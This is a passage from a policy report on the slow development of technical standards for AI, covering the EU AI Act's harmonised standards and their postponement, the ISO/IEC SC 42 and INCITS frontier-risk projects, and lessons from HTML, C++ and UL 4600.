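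- If the enquiry vote was positive and the boards skipped the Formal Vote, the standard would go straight to publication. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately.

The boards wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026. At the time, the first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so even the accelerated timetable would have missed that date by at least two months.

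### Postponing the law

The Commission proposed changes to the Act a month later, on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). JTC 21 was due to be in the middle of a four-day meeting in Copenhagen that day (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025).

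The result was the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. It lists late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
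| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The EU changed the law in less than eight months, while JTC 21 was already in its fourth year of work on the Commission's request.

The postponement may delay compliance for some systems by more than the sixteen or twelve months in the table. If a provider puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The recruitment company could launch its software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. The exemption is less useful for software that needs frequent redesign, but late standards can still leave some systems exempt long after the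 standards arrive.

### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first standard under the Act to give a presumption of conformity. The draft opened for public consultation on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

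CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies in every sector and specifies how a provider must set up, run and maintain its quality management system. According to CMS, the standard turns one article of the Act into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can implement and audit.

That helps the recruitment company show that it has an orderly process for checking its software. But EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so the presumption is little evidence that the rankings are accurate or fair. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the consumer organisation ANEC's part in the work, promises consumers stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". This seems optimistic while the standards on data, accuracy and human oversight are missing. A committee can probably agree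 more easily on how a company should organise its checks than on what results they must achieve.

The other standards were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its consultation to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter consultation by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and companies would then have no time to apply it before the duties began.

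| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | During the 2010s, for machine learning |
| First written concern | 2021, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act |
| Interim guidance | Also late, according to the 2026 regulation |
| Final standard | July 2026 for quality management; none in the other areas as of October 2026 |
| Official recognition | 14 October 2026 for quality management |

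The lag for EN 18286 is about five years, and the lag for the other areas is still growing. The comparison with aviation is rough because the Commission proposed a general law in 2021, whereas the aviation authorities responded to a technique that applicants wanted to use.

### Where six years go

European harmonised standards are generally slow to produce. In 2024 they took an average of 6.1 years from the start of work on the Commission's request to citation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. CEN and CENELEC published this figure after a March 2026 meeting between the Commission and a parliamentary committee, where speakers had mentioned an average of eight years.

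| Phase | Average time in 2024 | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | Commission |
| Drafting a text of European origin | 3.1 years | CEN and CENELEC, with reviews by the Commission's consultants |
| Drafting a text based on ISO/IEC work | 4.4 years | The same |
| Offering the published standard for citation | 0.3 years | CEN and CENELEC |
| Citing it in the Official Journal | 0.9 years | Commission |

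A standard goes through only one of the two kinds of drafting. The phases don't add up to exactly 6.1 years because the drafting times come from CEN and CENELEC's own data and the rest from a Commission evaluation.

CEN and CENELEC say they account for around half of the total time. By their own figures, the share is closer to 57% for a European text and 64% for one based on ISO/IEC work, although some of that time goes to answering the consultants. They also say that the extra procedures for harmonised standards are the main cause of longer timelines. Ordinary European standards took 2.6 years to draft, or 2.7 if based on ISO/IEC work. Harmonisation therefore seems to add about six months to a European text but almost 21 months to one based on ISO/IEC work.

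The consultants' reviews can't fully explain that difference, since they apply to both kinds. A likelier reason is that ISO and IEC write for the whole world, so the European committee has to adapt the text to EU law and may have to agree on the changes with the international committee. The figures are also averages, and the harmonised standards the Commission asks for may cover harder subjects. Even so, starting from an international text doesn't seem to save time when a standard needs legal effect in Europe.

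EN 18286 was no slower than these averages. CEN and CENELEC adopted it 3.1 years after the Commission's request, which is the average time for drafting a European text. Citation took another three months, compared with the usual 1.2 years. For the AI Act, the Commission reviews standards with its own staff instead of consultants, and its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, so they can point out legal problems early. Both practices may have saved time.

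The deadline was the less realistic part of the plan, because the Commission gave JTC 21 less than two years to cover ten areas of a new field. If the work had taken the average time for 2024, companies could have relied on the standards from autumn 2027, or from around the end of 2028 if the standards were based on ISO/IEC work. The law's new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 are close to what an ordinary forecast would have suggested at the start.

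### Speed against consensus

The October 2025 measures give companies a better chance of having standards in time. Without a standard, the recruitment company has to make its own case that it complies. A large company can hire lawyers and testers to do this, but a small one may have to delay its product or leave the market. An imperfect standard would at least give everyone the same starting point, and JTC 21 could improve it later.

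The case against the measures is that they weaken consensus by letting the committee publish before answering objections. ISO allows the same shortcut only for drafts that need no technical changes.

Suppose a national body supports the draft on data quality but asks for a stricter test of whether hiring software treats men and women equally. JTC 21 could add the test before the final vote under the normal procedure, but under the shortcut it publishes the draft without it. Once the Commission has cited the published standard, companies that follow it can get the presumption of conformity. The stricter test has to wait for the next version, which could take years at the usual pace.

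Some safeguards remain. National bodies know the rules when they vote, so they can reject a draft they would accept only with changes. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations that take part in the system with EU support. The Commission must still judge a standard satisfactory before citing it, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object afterwards.

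The working groups' reduced role may matter more than the missing Formal Vote, which comes when most of the work is done. A small drafting group decides what the text says, and experts outside it can only react to its draft.

The postponement has weakened the argument for the shortcut. In October 2025 the boards were trying to limit how far the standards would miss the legal deadline, but the first deadline is now sixteen months later. JTC 21 could use some of the extra time to answer serious objections before publication, and skip the final vote only for texts that attract few. It would still have to move quickly, as the timetable for EN 18286 shows.

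### Who is in the committee

Outsiders have trouble judging whether the drafting group, or JTC 21 as a whole, is balanced. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal the identity or employer of anyone else who attended without that person's consent. On JTC 21's document platform, even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert.

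The available figures on industry's share of participants conflict. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants and said there were more than 200 registered experts. A year later it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of respondents. The questionnaire may have missed many industry experts, and some experts counted as independent may be consultants with industry clients, but outsiders cannot check either possibility.

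Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents made public, and rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that expert-group rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and therefore any company that sells AI systems. The committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. The Commission also pointed out that a small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that ANEC has experts in every working group. This answers the demand for those rules fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the affiliations have to stay secret.

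The two sides also disagreed about a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the judgment doesn't cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, states that the court had not decided whether a public interest could justify releasing documents about the process.

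The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

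Publishing agendas, minutes and affiliations would probably slow the work very little, since it takes some administrative effort but no further vote. It would be particularly useful for the six drafts that a small group is finishing.

### From six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the current rules. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports. The main changes concern speed:

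- **Deadlines:** the regulation would set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests.
- **Interim deliverables:** companies could use these to support their case for conformity while the full standard is still in development.
- **Outside specifications:** under certain conditions, the system could make more use of technical specifications from elsewhere. Other standards organisations could also help with urgent or highly specialised work.
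- **Common specifications:** the Commission could write the technical rules itself as a fallback.

Saving two years, for a total of four, will require faster drafting, especially for texts based on ISO/IEC work, which take more than four years to draft. Clearer deadlines alone will not save that much time, since JTC 21 already had deadlines, and faster work by the Commission would not be enough either. In 2024, drafting a European text and offering it for citation took 3.4 years on average, and the Commission's request and citation took another 2.6 years. If drafting took as long as before, the Commission would have to complete both of its steps in about seven months to reach four years. CEN and CENELEC now offer standards for citation as soon as they publish them, and the Commission had cut its citation time to 0.7 years by 2026.

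Using outside specifications could shorten the drafting because part of the work would already be done. EU experts would still have to check that the text fits the law, and the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that even a good document may not fit.

Interim deliverables may be the most useful idea. They resemble the issue papers and position papers that let aircraft makers use new techniques for years before a standard existed. They wouldn't speed up the final standard, but companies could use them while they wait for it. Their usefulness will depend on how much legal protection they give.

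The AI Act already allows the Commission to adopt common specifications itself, and a company that follows them also gets a presumption of conformity. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text, and only if no suitable standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable time. Two missed deadlines could have given the Commission a reason to act, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps instead.

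The Commission's caution about writing common specifications is understandable, because it would have to settle the same technical questions as JTC 21 with fewer experts and without the agreement of the companies that must apply the result. A common specification would avoid the need for consensus, but it would not supply the missing knowledge of how to measure, for example, an AI system's robustness. The threat of one may still be useful, because it gives JTC 21 a reason to finish its standards.

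The proposal would also strengthen the standards bodies' duties to involve civil society, academia, public authorities and small companies, and add transparency requirements. These changes could write some of the Ombudsman's requests into law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards.

### No request for general-purpose models

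All ten areas concern high-risk systems. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act, and a harmonised standard could give their providers a presumption of conformity too. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard. It instead refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not give them that presumption.

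Frontier models are the most capable of these models, so no European standards committee has a mandate from the Commission to specify how developers must meet the Act's duties for them. If the recruitment company builds its software on a frontier model, the high-risk standards will apply to the recruitment software but won't specify how the model's developer should test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

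The Commission's fallback is to adopt common specifications, but it can do so only after requesting a standard. It hasn't requested one for general-purpose models, so it currently can't adopt common specifications for them.

If the Commission started preparing a request in January 2027, developers could rely on the resulting standard in early 2033 at the 2024 average pace, or in early 2031 if the new regulation achieves its aim. Developers would release many new models in that time. JTC 21 also has other standards to finish, and the 2026 regulation calls for further texts, without undue delay, for products covered by both the AI Act and another product law.

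The EU began applying duties to providers of general-purpose models in August 2025 without waiting for a standard, and began enforcing them a year later. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The EU could regulate frontier models sooner because the start of those duties did not depend on a standard, but their developers are less certain what will count as compliance.

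## ISO and IEC standards for general-purpose and frontier AI

Any member country of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, can propose a standard for frontier models without a request from the European Commission. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has published about 45 documents since. None of them gives developers a method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the projects that come closest were still at an early stage in June 2026.

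### What SC 42 has produced

| Date | Published so far | In development |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 |
| 2022 | 14 | 29 |
| September 2024 | 32 | 44 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 |

The first row comes from an archived ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 web page. The others come from the committee's annual plans: *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2022), *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, listed 45 published documents in April 2026.

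In the year to September 2025, SC 42 published eight documents and added 17 projects. At eight a year, it would need more than seven years to finish its 61 current projects. It will probably take less time, since it published twelve documents the year before, but it is adding projects faster than it publishes documents. In 2024, the committee named training new editors as one of its challenges.

Most of the documents cover subjects relevant to all AI systems, such as data quality, bias and system life cycles. Even the basics took time, and a year after the first meeting the vocabulary working group was still replacing five definitions of "artificial intelligence" with one. The published document closest to frontier safety is probably TS 8200, from April 2024, which gives a basic framework for keeping automated AI systems controllable.

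### How long the documents took

| Document | Subject | Start | Published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | October 2018 | 2023 | More than 4 years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | April 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| TS 6254 | Explaining how a model behaves | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| TS 12791 | Reducing unwanted bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 3 years |
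| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for certification bodies | October 2022 | July 2025 | 2 years 9 months |

The starting point is the meeting where SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a vote, according to the committee history published by ISO/IEC. For ISO/IEC 42001, it is the meeting where the committee approved a study to justify the project. The committee had set up an advisory group on management systems six months before that meeting. It approved the project plan in October 2020. ISO/IEC 23894, which began as a German proposal, contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company can follow it but can't be certified to it.

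The slowest document in the table, TS 6254, is a technical specification, a format meant to be quicker to produce than a full standard. David Filip, who leads SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, explained the delay in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024). The experts had reached "strong consensus" on the comments, but putting the changes into the text was complicated, and editorial problems then delayed the ballot. The project already had a nine-month extension to November 2024, and the specification came out ten months after that deadline.

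### Moving to the 36-month track

Between April and October 2024, SC 42 moved eight projects from shorter tracks to the 36-month one, the longest then available:

- the two amendments that add generative AI to its basic documents
- a report on displaying data quality
- a specification on verifying and validating AI systems
- a standard on statistical tests of neural networks
- a standard on AI that nudges people's behaviour
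- the second edition of a standard on quality models
- a report on AI in health informatics

Most of the changes appear in *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The committee allowed extra time for the quality models despite an objection from the United Kingdom, and for the health report despite an objection from Japan.

Filip's report suggests that this is due more to a shortage of working time than to disagreement. His group alone held 41 teleconferences between the April and October meetings. The project on statistical tests still had to cancel two meetings because nobody had contributed anything to discuss. The nudging project had started at JTC 21, the European committee, on what Filip called an "aggressive timeline". It had to deal with difficult ballot comments, and someone had to move its text by hand from the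 European drafting system to ISO's.

Joint work with Europe also lengthened the schedule for the bias specification, which got 36 months so that SC 42 and JTC 21 could hold a second ballot. That ballot passed by 28 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions.

Some of the changes appear to have been precautionary. Filip thought the quality models could still meet their 24-month limit if a committee draft was ready by the end of 2024, but SC 42 moved them to the longer track anyway. The longer track was still too short for other projects. In April 2024 the committee planned to publish the specification on verification and validation in July 2025. Six months later it asked for another nine-month extension, and the planned date became July 2026.

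### Adding generative AI to the vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI, and ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine-learning system. SC 42 had worked on both since 2018 and published them in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Neither defined a large language model, so the committee had to amend them.

| Step, for both amendments | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
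|---|---|---|
| SC 42 registers the projects | 27 October 2023 | 11 |
| SC 42 moves them to 36 months | 26 April 2024 | 17 |
| Committee drafts go out for comment | 21 October 2024 | 23 |
| Enquiry vote opens | 25 August 2025 | 33 |
| Enquiry vote closes | 17 November 2025 | 36 |
| Forecast publication | 17 March 2027 | 52 |

The vocabulary draft, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), is about a dozen pages long, and the framework draft is about five. The vocabulary draft defines terms such as "prompt", "token" and "foundation model" (a model that people can use for, or easily adapt to, a wide range of tasks). It also describes AI alignment, in a few lines, as the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations, but it sets no requirements for developers.

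SC 42 circulated the committee drafts a year ahead of the revised schedule, so it wasn't simply using up the time it had. But the project records from May and June 2026 show no progress after the enquiry vote, and the forecast is almost five months later than the October 2026 target. Three weeks before the vote on the first amendments closed, the committee registered a second amendment to each document. One of these is recorded in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* (2025).

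These 52 months are counted from commercial use. No safety authority was waiting for the definitions, so this isn't a lag in the sense used for aircraft. The delay probably did little harm, because developers could explain their own terms and the EU wrote its own definition of a general-purpose model into the AI Act.

The pace is still discouraging. If SC 42 needs more than four years to respond to ChatGPT with definitions, it will probably struggle to agree faster on how dangerous a model may be. But definitions are a low priority. The committee finished its rules for certification bodies in under three years, perhaps because companies seeking certification were waiting for them.

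### What a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 means

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services. It requires the organisation to set up, run, maintain and keep improving an AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities to named people and decide which risks it will accept. It must also assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

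Suppose a certified company trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. The company's own policy allows it to release a model that completes fewer than 50 of 100 simulated attacks, and the new model completes 45. The engineers add a filter that refuses suspicious requests, the safety manager records the remaining risk, and the directors approve the release and plan a review in six months.

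An auditor would find a policy, a test, a record of the risk and a signature, so the company would keep its certificate. Yet anyone who got past the filter would have a tool that succeeds in almost half of its attacks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on this capability, so the company could have chosen a limit of 90 attacks, written down its reasons and released a far more dangerous model under the same certificate.

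The certificate still has some value. An auditor could object if the company had skipped the test or ignored its own limit, and the records would make a reckless decision harder to hide. The standard also applies to models that nobody had imagined in 2023, because it leaves the limits, which may need frequent revision, to each company.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, expects the standard to help organisations develop and use AI that is "safe and secure more than ever before". This is plausible for a company that had no procedures, but a frontier developer that already tests its models and documents its decisions would gain less.

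The rules for certification bodies appeared nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, and guidance on implementing the standard was still in preparation in June 2026. SIST, the Slovenian standards body, published the European edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026. Becoming a European standard gives ISO/IEC 42001 no special status under the AI Act, for which the Commission had found it unsuitable.

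### Testing, incidents and safety

Part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is the most advanced of the projects relevant to frontier models. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. SC 42 was already discussing a project on red teaming in September 2024. The vote on the proposal for Part 8 closed in June 2025, and work began that September. ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, showed a working draft in June 2026 that had not reached the committee draft stage.

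A common method would be useful because test results depend heavily on how people run the test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question 2% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. If the answers are independent, a tester who asks 50 times has a chance of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of getting at least one harmful answer. One laboratory could honestly report that the model refused, and another that it could be made to comply. A standard that required both to state the number of attempts would at least make the difference visible.

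Singapore proposed the project, which builds on the country's own testing guides. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, which is premature for a working draft. The scope covers methods for testing and for interpreting and documenting the results, but mentions no pass mark. It is also limited to systems that take text prompts and produce text. It doesn't clearly include models that operate a computer by themselves, which can do damage without writing a harmful answer.

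A second ISO/IEC project, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* (number 25870), was at the same stage in June 2026. Data elements are the fields of a report, such as the date, the system involved and the harm done. If every developer filled in the same fields, authorities could count and compare incidents across companies and countries. A law or contract would still have to require the reports.

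The broadest item, on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, is the least advanced. It is a preliminary work item in SC 42, not yet a project, and is led by James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), a podcast page from May, describes the item as new. If the committee used the full two years allowed for preliminary work and then the full 36 months, the text would reach its final vote around mid-2031, or a year later with an extension.

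Gealy also edits the testing specification and co-edits JTC 21's risk management standard. That should help keep the three documents consistent, but it also suggests that few people are available to do this work.

Countries disagree about which projects to start. In October 2024, SC 42 had just voted 23 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to launch a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI. At the meeting that month, Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a vote on a proposed standard for the quality of generative AI's output. Despite the objections, the committee listed both subjects among its new areas of work by 2025.

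Its plans for more advanced AI are vague. In the 2025 plan, the working group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" under "5 years+". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The entry covers only one group's future projects and does not mention safety. Still, if the group began a document in 2030, it would probably not be published before 2033.

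### The American project on frontier risks

INCITS, an American standards body for information technology, has started a narrower project to write a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. The project number is INCITS 594202x, where "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication.

In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, public authorities, academics and civil society to take part. ANSI is the American member of ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat. The notice mentions models that could help create advanced cyber or biological threats, a subject that SC 42's published work does not cover. The notice gives no date for a draft.

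Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, promised in the notice that the standard will ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The project has some advantages, since it covers one subject, needs no vote among dozens of countries, and can draw on developers' existing test methods and internal policies. But INCITS works by consensus, and the participants may disagree most about the limits. If they settle for a framework in which each company sets its own limits, the standard will have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

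ANSI could later submit the finished standard to SC 42 through the procedure for existing documents, if other countries would accept the text almost unchanged.

### Whether the leading developers take part

At least some AI developers take part in INCITS. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has publicly backed the project. ANSI also announced a conference session about it for July 2026, with Meserole as moderator and speakers from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The notice doesn't list the people drafting the text, so it's unclear how much each developer contributes.

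SC 42 is harder to judge because its published lists of officers and editors give each person's country but not their employer. An outsider can't tell how many of them work for frontier developers, which is also true at JTC 21. In 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, and about 250 people usually attend its main meetings.

Outside organisations can also contribute through formal liaisons. SC 42 has more than 85, including the World Economic Forum and MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons is helping to write Part 8 of the testing series, and it reports that two other parts cite its benchmarks as examples.

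The developers' participation matters because they know the most about how their models fail and which tests still work on the newest ones. But they also have an interest in limits that their next model can meet, so the INCITS group needs enough independent experts to challenge them. ANSI has invited academics and civil society groups, but they may find it harder than a large company to pay someone to attend meetings for several years.

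## Living standards and fixed release schedules

ISO and IEC publish a standard as an edition, leave the text unchanged for years and then open a new project to replace it. HTML, the language used to write web pages, once had editions too, but its editors now update a single text whenever a correction or new feature is ready. Other committees still publish editions, but on a fixed schedule or whenever enough changes have been approved. These methods might help AI standards keep up with new models.

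### How HTML gave up editions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which then ran the HTML standard, published HTML 4.01 in December 1999 and turned to XHTML, a stricter language built on the data format XML. In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) because they thought W3C was losing interest in HTML and ignoring what web developers needed, according to WHATWG's *FAQ*.

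The new group's proposals grew into HTML5. Meanwhile, W3C's XHTML 2 was going "nowhere very, very slowly", according to the book *HTML5 for Web Designers*. In October 2006, W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, admitted that the move to XML wasn't working. A few months later, W3C restarted its HTML work, using the WHATWG text as a basis.

The two organisations disagreed about when the text would be finished. In January 2011 WHATWG announced in *HTML is the new HTML5* that it would drop the version number and stop producing snapshots with formal calls for comments. W3C still wanted a finished edition. Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019) describes how the two groups divided the editing in 2012. W3C published HTML5 in October 2014, almost 15 years after HTML 4.01. By then, browsers had supported many of its features for years.

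There were now two competing texts, each presented as the standard. In April 2018 W3C planned to approve version 4.1 of the DOM standard, which describes how programs read and change a web page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla objected, and the standard did not go forward even though W3C had hundreds of other members, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

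W3C gave up its separate versions of HTML and DOM in May 2019. Under its agreement with WHATWG (W3C, 2019), WHATWG develops both standards, while W3C comments on them and endorses dated snapshots. The agreement is only "a voluntary statement of intent", but it didn't need legal force because the browser makers already followed WHATWG's text.

### How a change gets into the text

Anyone can publicly propose a change to HTML without paying a fee or becoming a member. For example, a developer at a bank could propose an attribute that makes the browser erase a form field when the user leaves the page. But contributors must promise to license any relevant patents free of charge, under rules WHATWG announced in *Further working mode changes*, and those who work in web technology need their employer to sign too.

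The developer then needs support from companies that make browser engines, the software that turns HTML into a visible page. Under the WHATWG checklist for changes, at least two implementers should be interested and none opposed. Implementers can express interest without committing to build the feature. Someone also has to write tests that show whether a browser handles the attribute correctly, and file a bug report for each main engine.

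Only the editor or a deputy can change the text. Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, the editor must first make sure no participant has an unresolved substantive objection. A participant who disagrees with the editor's final answer can appeal to a steering group appointed by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which can overrule or remove the editor. The disputed passage is labelled "Objection Pending" in the meantime. If nobody appeals, the attribute joins the standard as soon as the editor publishes the change.

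WHATWG began requiring tests after several changes to its standards went wrong. Its *Improving interoperability* (2017) lists a 2007 change that called for an extra line break when browsers write out a block of preformatted text. Opera implemented the change in 2012 and Mozilla did in 2016, but Mozilla removed it after finding that it broke existing web pages. An editor can change a living standard in a day, but this mistake took nine years to discover. In *Working mode*, Anne van Kesteren hoped that requiring tests and implementer support would keep the group from having to revisit old decisions.

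WHATWG aims for "rough, informal consensus", which is weaker than ISO's version because one editor judges the support and four competing companies hear appeals. The group can work quickly partly because mistakes in the text are easy to reverse.

### Snapshots for patents and citation

A company can't check its patents against text that hasn't been written yet, so about every six months the editor publishes a Review Draft, a dated copy of the standard without the disputed passages. Participants then have a limited time to exclude particular patents from the free licence. WHATWG wants everyone except the lawyers to use the living text, including other standards bodies that need to cite it.

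Léonie Watson (2019) told W3C's HTML group that W3C planned to turn every second snapshot of WHATWG's DOM standard into a formal W3C standard, starting with the snapshot of 18 June 2019. W3C's *Call for Review* (2020) gave 25 June 2020 as the deadline for comments on that snapshot's proposed approval. By then, WHATWG was due to have published two newer snapshots.

Daniel Glazman, who had represented the French electricity company EDF at W3C for many years, wrote on a W3C mailing list that most industries need an HTML specification that can be frozen and cites only other frozen documents. Van Kesteren replied that frozen editions were a "fiction" because most of them had glaring problems. On another W3C list, Philippe Le Hegaret forwarded a post that gave the example of XML, which officially has fixed editions but has changed so much that programs written for the original no longer conform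 to the current one.

A power company has to know which text it tested its software against, but a browser maker that copies a known error from a standard will produce a browser that fails on real pages. Domenic Denicola suggested citing the living text together with a snapshot of one revision. Readers would normally follow the current text and use the snapshot if a term they needed had disappeared. In *The Flowing Standard*, W3C similarly argued that stable snapshots and a continuously edited version can coexist, as they do in ordinary software development.

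### C++: a release every three years

The C++ programming language committee works under JTC 1, like SC 42, and its drafts go through ISO's voting stages. It published its first standard in 1998 and, apart from a set of corrections in 2003, took 13 years to produce the next version. It had chosen the main features first and then waited for them to be ready. One of those features was concepts, which let programmers state what a type must be able to do for general-purpose code to accept it. The committee worked on it for years before removing it from the draft in July 2009.

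The committee now fixes the release date and lets the contents vary. It accepts new features for about two years, sends a draft to the national standards bodies and spends most of the third year dealing with their comments. Features that aren't ready wait for the next release.

| Version | Published by ISO | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| C++98 | September 1998 | – |
| C++11 | September 2011 | 13 years |
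| C++14 | December 2014 | 3 years 3 months |
| C++17 | December 2017 | 3 years |
| C++20 | December 2020 | 3 years |
| C++23 | October 2024 | 3 years 10 months |

Concepts finally arrived in C++20. In July 2019, the committee removed another major feature, contracts, from that release because members still disagreed about its design. Contracts are the same kind of preconditions and postconditions that DO-332 uses for aircraft software. The committee accepted a new design in 2025 for C++26. Contracts came six years late, but the rest of C++20 was on time. Supporters of a feature also have less reason to push it through unfinished when the next release is only three years away.

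The schedule can't control when a standard is published. The committee finished the technical work on C++23 in February 2023, but ISO took another 20 months to publish it. The delay did little harm because the working draft is public and compiler makers had already started implementing it.

C++ shows that an ISO committee can publish every three years if its members agree to leave things out. Doing so is riskier in a safety standard. Programmers can manage for a few years without a language feature such as concepts, but if a safety committee postpones the most difficult hazard, companies may sell products with that hazard anyway. ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, addresses this by barring its use for software above Level C. An AI standard with a fixed release date would need a similar rule for the systems it doesn't yet cover.

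### UL 4600: continuous maintenance

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars. Its first edition came out in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third, which added material on heavy trucks, in March 2023. The standard is under continuous maintenance, so anyone can propose a change without waiting for a periodic review. A panel that includes manufacturers, insurers and public authorities votes on the proposals. The text stays fixed between revisions, so it is easier to cite than the HTML standard.

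The standard requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for road tests.

A company that makes delivery robots, for example, might claim that its robot doesn't injure pedestrians. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the robot detects people in the dark and stops in time. The evidence could include camera tests at night and measurements of braking distance on wet pavements. UL 4600 lists subjects the argument must address and common mistakes to avoid, and an independent assessor checks the result.

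The company must also choose measurements that show whether its claims remain true once the robot is in use. If it claims that the robot misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 and street data show that it misses three, the company has to correct the robot or the argument.

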